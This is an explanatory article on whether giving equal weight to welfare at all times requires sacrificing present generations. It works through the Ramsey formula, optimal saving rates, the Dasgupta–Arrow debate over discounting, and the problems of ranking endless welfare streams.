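# Undiscounted utility over long futures: does equal weight for all times mean neglecting present welfare?

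## What does it mean to give every time the same weight?

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, an agent gives every time the same weight if a benefit counts equally whatever its date. Economists call this zero discounting of welfare, or undiscounted utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the economist Partha Dasgupta traces the idea to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". In 1928 Frank Ramsey, who thought discounting welfare was ethically wrong, built a mathematical theory of saving on the same assumption. This raises a problem if humanity lasts for many thousands of years, because the people alive now are then a tiny part of everyone whose welfare counts, and an agent who maximises total welfare might sacrifice them for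 the rest.

Suppose a planner has £1 million. She can give it to people alive today, or invest it at 5% a year and give the proceeds, about £5.5 million, to people alive in 35 years. She is certain that those people will exist and that the money will reach them, and she gives welfare the same weight whenever it occurs. Whether she should invest depends on how rich the later people are, as well as on how much the money grows.

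### The weighted sum

Welfare is how well a life, or a stretch of it, goes for the person who lives it. Write $u(t)$ for the welfare of everyone alive in period $t$, added together, and $w(t)$ for the weight that the agent puts on that period. The value of a history of $T$ periods is then

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w(t)\,u(t).$$

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives a continuous-time version of this sum as the standard value function in the literature. She points out that including a weight in the formula does not commit anyone to discounting, because the weight can equal 1 at every date. Equal weighting means that $w(t) = 1$ for all $t$.

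Anyone who writes value as a sum assumes that each moment of a life can be judged separately and the results added up, and that a unit of welfare counts the same whether a well-off or a badly-off person gets it. The usual version also assumes that the same people exist whatever the planner does. As Greaves notes, anyone who uses the sum to compare a future of ten billion people with a future of none also accepts total utilitarianism, the view that extra people with good lives make the world better by adding to the total.

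The usual alternative to equal weighting is exponential discounting, with $w(t) = 1/(1+\delta)^t$, or $e^{-\delta t}$ in continuous time. Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which the agent values welfare less only because it comes later. At δ = 1%, welfare a century away has a weight of 0.37 and welfare 500 years away a weight of 0.007. At δ = 3%, the weight after a century is 0.05.

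The phrase "constant time-weighting" could mean a constant weight or a constant discount rate, and over long periods these are nearly opposites. With a constant weight, a year in the far future counts as much as this one, whereas a constant discount rate above zero shrinks the weight by the same percentage every year, so that a year in the far future counts for almost nothing. (A constant weight is the special case in which the discount rate is zero.) Both are attractive because the ratio between the weights of 2050 and 2060 is the same whether a planner calculates it in 2030 or in 2040, so the mere passing of time gives her no reason to change her plans.

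### Discounting goods without discounting welfare

Planners mostly deal in money and goods, and an agent who gives welfare at every time the same weight (δ = 0) can still have good reasons to value a pound in 2060 less than a pound today.

Suppose that welfare depends on consumption, $c$, and that an extra pound adds less to people's welfare the more they already consume. The curvature, η, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. This value is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, so it falls by about η% when consumption rises by 1%. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

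Now let consumption per head grow at a rate $g$. After $t$ years it has grown by a factor of $e^{gt}$, so an extra pound at that date is worth

$$e^{-\delta t} \times (e^{gt})^{-\eta} = e^{-(\delta + \eta g)t}$$

as much as an extra pound today. The consumption discount rate, meaning the yearly rate at which extra goods lose value, is therefore

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Economists call this the Ramsey formula. The first term is a judgement about how much the date of welfare matters. The second comes from the expectation that later people will be richer and the fact that an extra pound is less useful to richer people.

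The French Lebègue report of 2005, one of the cases Greaves tabulates, set δ at zero, η at 2 and $g$ at 2%. That gives a discount rate of 0 + 2 × 2% = 4% a year. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in 35 years, so an extra euro then goes to someone twice as rich and does a quarter as much good. The calculation does not discount that person's welfare, so sparing them a year of pain would count in full.

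With the French numbers, the planner's £5.5 million buys about as much welfare in 35 years as £1.4 million would buy today. She should invest, but the advantage is much smaller than it first appeared. At a return of 3%, the fund would reach only £2.8 million, worth about £0.7 million today, and she should hand the money out now, even though she still gives every time the same weight. If she expected consumption to shrink, $g$ would be negative and she would value a later pound more than a present one.

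So a high discount rate on goods is poor evidence that someone cares little about future people. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and $g$ = 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. The Lebègue report gave future welfare slightly more weight than Stern did, yet its rate was nearly three times his. William Nordhaus, Stern's best-known opponent, used 5%, of which only one percentage point was pure time preference. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* makes the same distinction between ethical arguments for pure time preference and economic arguments that use time as a proxy for growth. It concludes that a discount rate represents neither kind of consideration well over the horizons of climate policy.

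### Risk, returns and ignorance

Governments often combine pure time preference with other considerations in a single discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the British finance ministry's rules for appraising public projects, sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years: 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (η = 1, $g$ = 2%) and 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk. At that rate, a benefit of £1 in 30 years counts for 36p. Without pure time preference, it would still count for only 41p.

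The Treasury discounts health at a separate rate of 1.5%, made up of 0.5% for time preference and 1% for risk. It leaves out the growth term because it reasons that an extra year of health, unlike an extra pound, does not lose value as people grow richer. Responding to the Treasury's recent review of these rules, the research centre CETEx made two compatible recommendations, to set pure time preference at zero and to keep a social discount rate built on the Ramsey formula.

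Risk is a reason to favour the present, but it has little to do with dates as such. A benefit with a one-in-ten chance of never arriving is worth nine-tenths as much in expectation, even if it is due next week. (Sidgwick allowed for such uncertainty. Whether the chance of human extinction can serve as a discount rate is a separate question.) Risk can also favour later benefits. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommends 3% for ordinary projects over the first 30 years but 1.5% for projects like pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is in serious trouble. The rates differ even though the dates are the same. The review accounts for pure time preference separately, giving 0 or 0.5% as its plausible range and settling on 0.5%.

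Returns on investment are another source of confusion. If money grows at 5%, nobody should pay £1 million now for a promise of £3 million in 35 years, because the same money could become £5.5 million. This applies to a planner with δ = 0 too. Greaves separates two questions: whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and whether it is better than some other investment. With the French numbers, a project that returns 4.5% passes the first test because it returns more than 4%, but it fails the second if another project returns 5%.

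The planner may also have no idea what people in 2300 will need, or whether her gift will help them. She should then expect less welfare per pound from it, which lowers her estimate of the gain in $u(t)$ but leaves the weight $w(t)$ at 1.

Suppose two people are equally well off and certain to exist, and each would certainly gain the same amount of welfare if helped, one in 2030 and the other in 2230. Someone who can help only one of them, and thinks it better to help the person in 2030 purely because 2030 comes first, has a pure time preference, meaning a positive δ.

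### The present's share of the total

Let each of $T$ periods contain the same amount of welfare, $u$. Under equal weighting the total is $Tu$, and the share that belongs to the present period is

$$\frac{u}{Tu} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

If history has ten centuries left, counting this one, this century holds a tenth of the value. If it has a million years left, this century holds one ten-thousandth. Larger or happier future populations would make the share smaller still, and it falls towards zero as $T$ grows. Discounting prevents this. With δ = 1%, the first year carries about 1% of all the weight from now to eternity and the first century about 63%, so extending the future cannot push their shares of the weight below those figures.

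The figure of $1/T$ is less alarming than it sounds, because a planner chooses between actions, not between "the present" and "the future" as blocks. What matters is the difference each action makes, so welfare that she cannot affect appears on both sides and cancels out. Suppose that a resource would produce 10 units of welfare if she used it today and 9 if she kept it for any later date. Then she should use it today, whether $T$ is three or three billion.

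Equal weighting leads to neglect of present welfare only if resources available now can produce more welfare later than they can now. The Ramsey formula makes this condition exact. For an agent with δ = 0, moving a little consumption from today to a later date raises total welfare only if the return on investment is greater than ηg. The 5% fund met this condition and the 3% fund did not.

The premise is often true, up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that whenever investment has a positive return, each unit of output people save yields more than one unit of later consumption, and that resources can be transferred only forward in time. If all times also get equal weight, the sum tilts towards the future. But the more the planner saves, the faster consumption grows, so ηg rises and the next pound saved does less good. How much the present has to save depends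 on when this effect becomes strong enough to limit further saving.

Diminishing returns can have some of this effect even without growth. David Gale's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses for a different purpose, is a cake that never spoils and never grows. Suppose there will be a hundred generations. Moving a slice from a generation with plenty to a generation with none always raises the total, so the best division gives each generation 1% of the cake, including the first, which could have eaten all of it.

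### Three meanings of "neglect"

Does the planner neglect the first generation when she divides the cake like that? It depends on what the complaint is.

Someone who says that equal weighting neglects the present may mean only that the present is a small share of total value. This follows arithmetically when $T$ is large. A planner can agree and still spend all the money on people alive now, if that is where it does the most good.

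The complaint may instead be that people alive now consume much less than they could have. Leaving them a hundredth of a cake is a mild case, since no later generation gets more. With productive investment, people alive now may give up consumption so that people who would be richer anyway can become richer still. Whether equal weighting has this result depends on returns, growth and the curvature of the utility function, so we can't tell from the weights alone.

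A more serious charge is that a planner might actively harm people alive now, breaking promises to them, taking what belongs to them or letting them be hurt, because later people would gain more than they lose. The weighted sum cannot justify this alone, because it only ranks outcomes. Greaves places it in the theory of the good, which concerns which outcomes are better, not the theory of the right, which concerns what an agent ought to do. Maximising consequentialists connect the two by holding that one must always bring about the best available outcome. Other philosophers hold that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them, or that promises and rights forbid certain acts even when they would do more good. A planner can set $w(t) = 1$ and hold any of these views.

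Three arguments try to show that equal weights require real sacrifice from people alive now, and each adds a different premise. In the argument from saving, returns on investment are so high that each generation should put aside much of its income for the next. In the argument from an endless horizon, $T$ is infinite, so a permanent gain, however small, eventually adds up to more than any one-time sacrifice. In the argument from extinction risk, present resources could slightly raise the chance that there is a long future at all. If that future is large enough, the slight increase is worth more than anything the same resources could do for people now.

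## How much would the present have to save for the future?

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if enjoyment counts equally at every date. His answer was far more than any nation saved. Economists still disagree about whether equal weighting or the rest of the calculation is at fault.

Ramsey imagined a community that lasts for ever, with a fixed population whose tastes never change. It produces goods with labour and capital, and each year it divides its output between consumption and new capital. The only inventions are those that result from having more capital. No war or earthquake destroys the savings, and no selfish later generation squanders them.

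### Ramsey's rule

If this community enjoys itself at some positive rate for ever, its total enjoyment is infinite under both a thrifty plan and a wasteful one. To get round this, Ramsey assumed that the economy can reach, or at least approach, a highest rate of enjoyment, which he called "bliss". There might be such a limit because extra capital eventually stops adding to output, or because people eventually have all the goods they can use. He then added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of bliss over time, and looked for the plan with the smallest total.

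Suppose bliss is 10 units a year. A community that enjoys 5 units this year, 8 next year and 10 in every later year has a total shortfall from bliss of 5 + 2 = 7. If it enjoyed 7, 7, 8, 9 and then 10 for ever, the total would be 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. The first plan is better because its total shortfall is smaller, even though the community is worse off in the first year.

Write $u(c)$ for the enjoyment that a year's consumption $c$ provides, $u'(c)$ for the marginal utility of consumption (the extra enjoyment from one more pound), and $B$ for bliss. Leaving aside the unpleasantness of work, which Ramsey also counted, the rule for the best plan is

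$$\text{saving} \times u'(c) = B - u(c).$$

John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a simple explanation of the rule. Suppose a community that saves £300 a year spends one more pound. It gains $u'(c)$ in utility, but it then needs an extra 1/300 of a year, a little over a day, to build up the same capital, and everything after that happens a day later too. Over the whole future, it gets about one more day at its present level of enjoyment, $u(c)$, and one less day at bliss, $B$, a loss of $(B - u(c))/300$. Under the best plan the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both sides by 300 gives the rule, $300\,u'(c) = B - u(c)$.

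Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year. He supposed that spending £200 provides 3 units of enjoyment, that spending one more pound would add 1/60 of a unit, and that bliss is 8 units. If the family saves the other £300, the amount saved times the enjoyment from one more pound of spending is 300 × 1/60 = 5. This equals the shortfall from bliss, 8 − 3 = 5, so the family should save 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that the rule requires saving "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

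The interest rate doesn't appear in the rule. In Keynes's argument, spending an extra pound delays the whole programme by a day whatever the return on capital, so the return matters only if it changes the level of bliss.

### Ten generations, or a hundred

The effect of the future's length is easier to see when the future is finite. Nakano and Nishimura (2016), in *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon*, work through a case in which welfare is the logarithm of consumption (so η = 1) and each generation is one person. Generation 0 starts with capital $k$, which produces $ak$ units of goods. The generation consumes some of these and leaves the rest to the next generation, which turns each unit into $a$ units again. Another $T$ generations follow generation 0, and the last one consumes everything left.

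A unit passed on turns into $a$ units, so the planner should keep passing units on until one more would be worth $a$ times as much to the giver as to the receiver. With logarithmic welfare an extra unit is worth $1/c$, and this point comes when the receiver consumes $a$ times as much as the giver. Consumption therefore grows by a factor of $a$ from each generation to the next. Since investments grow by the same factor, every generation uses up an equal part of the original stock, and generation 0 consumes

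$$c_0 = \frac{ak}{T+1}.$$

If nine more generations follow, the present generation consumes a tenth of what is available, and if ninety-nine follow, it consumes a hundredth. As the number of generations $T$ grows without limit, its share approaches zero.

If $ak$ = 100, $a$ = 2 and there are ten generations, generation 0 consumes 10 units and invests 90, which become 180. Generation 1 consumes 20 and invests 160, generation 2 consumes 40, and so on until the last generation consumes 5,120. Nakano and Nishimura conclude that in an endless future all generations would be equally non-existent. Any particular generation's consumption does approach zero as $T$ grows, but in every finite case the first generation is the poorest and the last is the richest.

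Generation 0 would get the same 10 of the 100 units if $a$ were 1, as with the cake that never grows. With logarithmic welfare, a higher return gives more reason to save, but it also makes later people richer, which reduces the reason to save by the same amount. Pure time preference sets a minimum for the first generation's share. If δ is 1% a year and a generation lasts 30 years, generation 0 consumes about 26% of what is available even when the future is endless.

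These are shares of everything a generation inherits, including the capital itself, so they are not saving rates in the usual sense, which are shares of income. If each period is a year and capital earns 4%, a planner with £100 of capital has £104 available, of which £4 is income. With ten years left, she should spend £10.40 this year and run the capital down. With 26 years left, she should spend exactly her income, so equal weights lead her to save only if the future is longer than that. With a hundred years left, she should spend £1.04 and save 74% of her income, and with a thousand years left, she should save 97%.

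### Saving at a constant return

Now suppose the future is endless and capital $K$ always earns the same return, $r$, however much of it there is. The community's income is $rK$. The planner saves just enough that $r$ equals the discount rate in the Ramsey formula, $r = \delta + \eta g$, so consumption grows at $g = (r-\delta)/\eta$.

Capital has to grow at the same rate. If it grew more slowly, it would eventually run out. If it grew faster, people would be giving up consumption to build capital that nobody ever benefits from. A community that saves a share $s$ of its income adds $srK$ to its capital each year, so the capital grows at $sr$. Setting this equal to $g$ gives

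$$s = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}.$$

Ramsey had already found this formula in 1928, for the share of income from capital that a community should save. When δ = 0 it reduces to $1/\eta$, and the return drops out. With a return of 4%, the results are:

| Curvature, η | Pure time preference, δ | Share of income saved | Growth of consumption per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 66.7% | 2.7% |
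| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 25% | 1% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the share of income to be saved is the same however little capital the community starts with, so a nation on the edge of subsistence should save the same proportion as a rich one.

With δ = 0, the curvature has to be greater than 1. At η = 1 the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, and if people save everything for ever, nobody ever consumes anything. Yet a community that saves 98% will eventually be so much richer than one that saves 97% that its total welfare moves ahead and stays ahead, and 99% beats 98% in the same way. So every plan short of 100% has a better one above it, and 100% is the worst plan of all. (The next section takes up cases like this, in which an endless future has no best plan.)

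Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, assumes that η is greater than 1 because utility then has a ceiling. With η = 2, for instance, we can write $u(c) = -1/c$, which rises towards zero as consumption grows but never reaches it, so bliss is zero. An extra pound is worth $1/c^2$, so Ramsey's rule becomes saving × $1/c^2$ = $1/c$. Saving therefore equals consumption, and the community saves half its income, as in the table.

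### Where 97.5% and two thirds come from

The 97.5% figure comes from *Accounting for well-being*, Dasgupta's (2006) criticism of Stern's review. Dasgupta applied Stern's values, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, to an economy with no uncertainty and a 4% return. He called the resulting saving rate "patently absurd" and noted that Britain was saving about 15% of its national income.

Dasgupta objected to η = 1. In his view, this value gives so little weight to inequality that it would require people alive now to spend huge amounts on later generations who will probably be much better off. He had little problem with the 0.1%, which Stern chose to allow for the chance of extinction, and he agreed that later people's welfare should count about as much as ours. The Cato Institute's *Dasgupta Corrected* is an apology from a commentator who had suggested that his complaint was about the 0.1%.

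Arrow drew the opposite lesson. He took from a chapter on discounting that he had helped to write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the finding that η is 1.5 or less. With δ = 0, people should then save two thirds of their income or more, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He kept his estimate of η and concluded that δ must be positive, tentatively about 1%. (He also had a moral reply, that people need not sacrifice themselves completely to an obligation they accept.)

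Arrow cites Ramsey's admission about excessive saving as though it followed a calculation for an economy with a constant return. Ramsey actually makes it when introducing his example of a family with £500 a year. This doesn't affect the saving rate of two thirds, which follows from the formula.

It is less clear that his remedy works. At a 4% return, δ = 1% and η = 1.5 still give a saving rate of 50%. Leaving δ at zero and raising η to 2 would have given the same saving rate, and so helped the present generation just as much. To get down to Britain's 15% with η = 1.5, he would have needed δ = 3.1%.

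Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* distinguishes Dasgupta's objection that such saving rates are ethically too high from the economist Martin Weitzman's objection that they are too high to describe how people behave. Someone who thinks people save too little will not be troubled by Weitzman's objection.

The comparison with 15% is also a little unfair, because capital in this model includes everything that produces income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a 5% return and notes that this implies capital worth 20 years of output, whereas a typical estimate for factories, roads and buildings is about three years. The rest would have to be things like education, health and ecosystems. Much of what a country spends on schools therefore counts as saving in the model, though national accounts treat it as consumption. But no change in the accounting could bring the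 15% figure close to 97.5%.

### Diminishing returns and new technology

A bigger problem with the 97.5% figure is that it assumes a constant return. A country that put nearly all its income into capital would soon run out of projects that earn 4%. How much this matters depends on how far the economy is from the point at which more capital stops helping.

Ramsey's rule gives the saving rate when there is a ceiling on the income that capital can produce. With η = 2 and δ = 0, a community whose income could at most double should now save 41% of it, compared with 50% if there were no ceiling. If capital could raise income tenfold, the community should save 49%, so the ceiling hardly matters. The ceiling has a larger effect with η = 1, where the community should save 63% if income can double and 80% if it can grow tenfold. The ceiling also means that there is a best plan even though η = 1. In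 all these cases the saving rate falls towards zero as income approaches the ceiling, but generations that start far below it still have to save a lot.

New technology matters more. Ramsey saw that it could be a reason to save either more or less, because inventions create new needs that people can satisfy better if they have saved, but also let people produce more without having saved. In standard growth models, technology alone can keep raising output per head, with capital growing only fast enough to keep up with output.

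Suppose that technology lets consumption grow at a rate $g$ in the long run, that the population is constant, and that the owners of capital always receive a fixed share α of income. Capital is then worth $\alpha/r$ years of income. To make it grow at $g$, people must save a share $\alpha g/r$ of their income. The planner invests until the return has fallen to δ + ηg, so the long-run saving rate is

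$$s = \frac{\alpha g}{\delta + \eta g}.$$

With δ = 0, the optimal saving rate is $\alpha/\eta$, compared with $1/\eta$ in the constant-return model. If capital receives a third of income (α = 1/3), the planner should save 22% when η = 1.5 and 17% when η = 2. Stern's values, including his growth rate of 1.3%, give 31%. Most of the 97.5% therefore came from assuming that the return never falls and that people can get richer only by saving.

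These lower figures also have weaknesses. They apply to the long run, and an economy that started with too little capital would have to save more until it got there. They are also based on a narrow definition of capital, which leaves out education and health. If α is set at two thirds to include these, every figure doubles.

Adding technical progress to Ramsey's problem does not guarantee a low saving rate. James Mirrlees, one of the first economists to add it, got a high one. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, cite a summary of calculations by Mirrlees and Sukhamoy Chakravarty in which the present generation would have to save and invest around 50% of national product. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, treat the effect of technical progress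 on the saving argument as an open question, and mention in particular the progress that comes from experience in production.

### Can the curvature be chosen to fit?

Asheim and Buchholz reply more generally that equal weighting has no definite implications for saving until someone specifies the utility function, and that different functions can lead to very different paths.

In the simplest example, the first of two generations has two units of goods, and each unit it gives up becomes four units for the second. If welfare is the square root of consumption and both generations count equally, the first should consume 0.4 and the second 6.4. If the second generation gets half weight, they should consume 1 and 4. Equal weights also lead to 1 and 4 if welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The logarithm curves more sharply than the square root, and here that has the same effect as the discount.

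Their theorem covers endless futures with a constant population and no uncertainty, in three kinds of economy:

- In a linear economy, each unit invested produces a fixed amount greater than one unit in the next period, though the amount can differ between periods.
- In a Ramsey economy, more capital always adds to output, but by less and less, and the addition falls towards zero.
- In a Dasgupta–Heal–Solow economy, production also needs an exhaustible resource such as oil, and the resource's share of output does not become negligible compared with labour's.

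A path is efficient if no generation could consume more without another consuming less. Asheim and Buchholz prove that for every efficient path in these economies along which consumption never falls from one generation to the next, there is a utility function that makes that path the single best one under equal weights. The function is the same for every generation. It is continuous, never falls as consumption rises, and never gets steeper.

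Because investment is productive, giving a generation one more unit of consumption takes fewer of today's goods the later that generation lives. Later generations also consume at least as much as earlier ones, because consumption never falls. We can therefore draw a utility curve that gets flatter as consumption rises, with a slope at each generation's consumption that matches the amount of today's goods needed to give that generation one more unit. No transfer between generations can then raise total utility, since the receiver would gain no more than the giver loses.

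The proof allows some odd utility functions. To get a path on which every generation consumes the same amount and nobody saves to make later people richer, the utility function has to go flat at that level of consumption, as if consuming more would never benefit anyone. Asheim and Buchholz break ties by comparing consumption itself, so that the planner doesn't waste goods in such cases. The theorem doesn't cover paths on which consumption falls, so it can't be used to justify the present living at later people's expense.

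If nobody has a direct intuition about whether η should be 1.5 or 2.5, it seems reasonable to choose a value that leads to a tolerable saving rate. Economists on both sides of the argument do something similar. Arrow proposes testing a discount rate by the saving it implies, and Dasgupta uses the absurdity of a 97.5% saving rate as evidence against η = 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tjalling Koopmans, who studied these models in the 1960s, thought it foolish to settle on ethical assumptions before seeing what they imply.

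But a planner who chooses η in this way must accept its other consequences. In the constant-return model with δ = 0, a saving rate of 15% requires η = 6.7. An extra pound for someone twice as rich as you is then worth about a hundredth as much as a pound for you. Unless she has a reason to treat people alive today differently, she should be willing to take £100 from someone with an income of £60,000 even if only £1 of it reached someone with £30,000. Few people would agree to that. With η = 2 she would take at most £4 from the richer person to give the poorer one £1, which is much easier to defend, but people in the constant-return model would still have to save half their income.

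It also matters what the utility function represents. If it measures welfare itself, the rate at which the benefit of extra consumption falls is a fact, and the planner can't change it just because she dislikes the answer. Asheim and Buchholz take the function to represent society's aversion to inequality between generations, which they say nobody can observe in a market economy. That leaves η open to moral argument, but they acknowledge that ethical axioms alone are unlikely to settle its value. They regard their result as partly negative because equal weighting, as a general approach, rules out only the paths that efficiency and equal treatment of generations already rule out.

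They do think the curvature of the utility function is a better way to protect the present than pure time preference. In an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, any constant positive δ, however small, eventually drives consumption towards zero, even when steady consumption could have been sustained for ever. With equal weights and a suitable utility function, the planner can avoid this.

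A high η limits how much the present generation must save only while that generation is poorer than later ones. If people expected consumption to fall by 1% a year, a planner with δ = 0 and η = 6.7 would value an extra pound in 35 years at about ten pounds today, and would want far more saving than a planner with η = 1. Dasgupta similarly argues that a higher η could justify spending either more or less to prevent climate change, depending on whether the risk of disaster outweighs the expected growth in consumption.

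## What happens when the future has no end?

An endless future creates two problems for an agent who gives every time the same weight. First, total welfare may be infinite, so adding it up no longer shows which of two plans is better. Second, even if the agent can compare any two plans, every plan may have a better alternative, so none is best.

Totals can be infinite even when there is a best option, and there can be no best option even when every total is finite. If one policy gives people 1 unit of welfare every year forever and another gives them 2, both totals are infinite, yet the second policy is plainly better. Now suppose a village can hold only one feast, worth 1 unit this year, 2 next year, 3 the year after, and so on. Every total is finite and anyone can rank the plans, but there is no best year for the feast. Waiting forever is the worst plan, because then there is no feast.

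Infinite totals can arise even if we don't believe that humanity will last for ever. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that they come back unless we are absolutely certain that the future is finite.

### Comparing running totals

Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up shortfalls from bliss, which requires a highest level of enjoyment to measure from. The overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, needs no such level. One stream of welfare, $x$, is better than another, $y$, if its running total is ahead from some date on:

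$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i > \sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i \quad \text{for every } t \text{ after some date } T.$$

Suppose the people in period 1 can give up 4 units of welfare so that everyone in every later period has 3 units instead of 2.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sacrifice | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
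| Without it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The first stream's total catches up in period 5 and is ahead from period 6 on, so the first stream is better. If the sacrifice were 1,000 units instead of 4, the first stream would not be ahead until period 1,002, but it would still be better. This is the simplest form of the argument from an endless horizon.

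An agent with δ = 1% per period would value an extra unit every period forever at 100 units, and would refuse to give up more than that for it. An agent with equal weights would set the same limit if the gain shrank by 1% each period, because it would then add up to only 100 units in total. The argument therefore needs a permanent gain, and few of the things people build or save are permanent.

The criterion doesn't rank every pair of streams. Compare a steady stream of 5, 5, 5, 5, … with one that starts 6, 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, … and keeps alternating between 7 and 3 for ever. The running totals are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 for the first and 6, 9, 16, 19, 26 for the second. The stream with the higher total changes every period, so neither is better. They aren't equally good either. If they were, raising the second stream's first value from 6 to 6.1 should make that stream better, but the one with the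 higher total would still change every period.

### The postponed splurge

A go player who expects to live for ever shows how a plan can go wrong even when every comparison is clear. He gains 1 unit of welfare for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. He plays 120 games a week and wins 60% of them, for a net gain of 24 units. The local professional offers lessons that take up a whole week and reduce his welfare by 50 units. Each week of lessons turns 1% of his losses into wins.

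He loses 48 games a week, and turning a loss into a win is worth 2 units, so the first week of lessons brings him 0.96 units a week for ever. He gives up 74 units to take it, counting the games he misses, and makes them up in about a year and a half. For the second week he gives up slightly more and gains slightly less, but he still makes up the loss eventually. This takes about seven years for the hundredth week and about 500 years for the five-hundredth. Since his future has no end, he should take them all. But then he never plays another game, and he loses 50 units every week.

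This problem arises because the future is endless and there is also no end to how much the professional can improve. If he had only 40 weeks of material, the best plan, even with an endless future, would be to take all 40 weeks of lessons and then play go for the rest of time.

Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, found the same pattern in the saving problem when the population keeps growing. He later called it "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", a phrase quoted by Shiell (2005) in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. Saving earns people a return, and it also lets a later generation splurge by running down the capital. If the population is growing, more people enjoy a later splurge.

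The golden rule is economists' name for the highest consumption per head that a country can keep up for ever. At that level, the return on capital equals the rate of population growth. (With less capital per head, an extra pound per head would produce more than the country needs to provide new people with the same extra pound, and with more capital it would produce less.) Suppose a country at the golden rule has a million inhabitants, its population grows by 1% a year, and each inhabitant gives up £1 to invest. At a return of 1%, the fund and the population both double in 70 years, so two million people can then have £1 each. They are no richer than their ancestors, so £1 does each of them the same amount of good, and twice as many people gain as lost.

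If those two million people wait another 70 years, four million people can have £1 each, and 70 years after that, eight million can. So waiting is always better than spending the fund now. If every generation reasons like this, the first million people have given up £1 each and nobody ever gets anything for it.

With a constant population, the return at the golden rule would be zero in this model, because capital doesn't wear out. If a million people each gave up £1, a million later people would each get £1, with no overall gain. Ramsey assumed a constant population, which is partly why he found a best plan.

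Koopmans also found a best plan for a growing population by counting welfare per head. Each period then has the same weight however many people are alive in it, so giving up £1 per head now for £1 per head later is no improvement. The country should build up its capital until it reaches the golden rule and then stay there. The golden rule replaces Ramsey's bliss, which Koopmans thought was harder to imagine.

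But giving each period equal weight gives people unequal weight, because each person in a period with twice as many people counts half as much. With 1% population growth, people's weights fall over time exactly as if the planner had a pure time preference of 1%. If the planner instead adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each period, there is no best plan. Koopmans concluded that there seems to be no way to give equal weight to every individual in a population that grows forever. He thought this showed that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

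Shiell examines the effect of lengthening a finite horizon. For any last date there is a best plan, in which consumption rises steadily and people use up all the capital by the end. A later last date means less consumption at the start, and as the horizon grows without limit, consumption at any given date falls towards zero.

His own solution is to rule out any plan in which consumption ever falls. This removes any reason to save for a splurge, because consumption would fall when the splurge ended. There is a best plan among those that remain, in which the country builds up its capital to the golden rule and stays there, and the planner doesn't have to discount anyone's welfare. He also proposes a formula with the same result, which counts any departure from the golden rule as a loss, whether people consume more or less. But it also treats giving one generation more, with no one else getting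 less, as a change for the worse, which is hard to accept for someone who cares about welfare.

### Conditions that cannot all hold

Might there be a better rule than overtaking, one that ranks every pair of streams and still treats all times equally? Economists have tested this by writing down what such a rule should satisfy:

- *Completeness*: for any two streams, one is better or they are equally good.
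- *Equal treatment*: swapping the welfare of two periods, or of any finite number of periods, makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- *Pareto*: if one stream is at least as good as another in every period and better in some, it is better overall.
- *Continuity*: if a series of streams, all at least as good as some alternative, comes closer and closer to a final stream, then the final stream is at least as good as that alternative too.

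In 1960 Koopmans showed that a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto, a form of continuity and some conditions on how periods combine must show impatience in at least some cases. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* that he was thinking about a single consumer. In 1965 Peter Diamond addressed equal treatment directly, showing that no complete ranking of all endless streams satisfies equal treatment, Pareto and continuity together.

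Equal treatment, Pareto and one strict version of continuity contradict each other. Suppose a stream has 1 unit in the first period and nothing afterwards, (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Equal treatment implies that (0, 1, 0, 0, …) is just as good, as is (0, 0, 1, 0, …), and so on. As the unit moves later, the streams approach (0, 0, 0, 0, …), in the sense that the value in each period eventually becomes 0 and stays there. Continuity then implies that the stream of zeros is at least as good as the original stream, but Pareto implies that it is worse.

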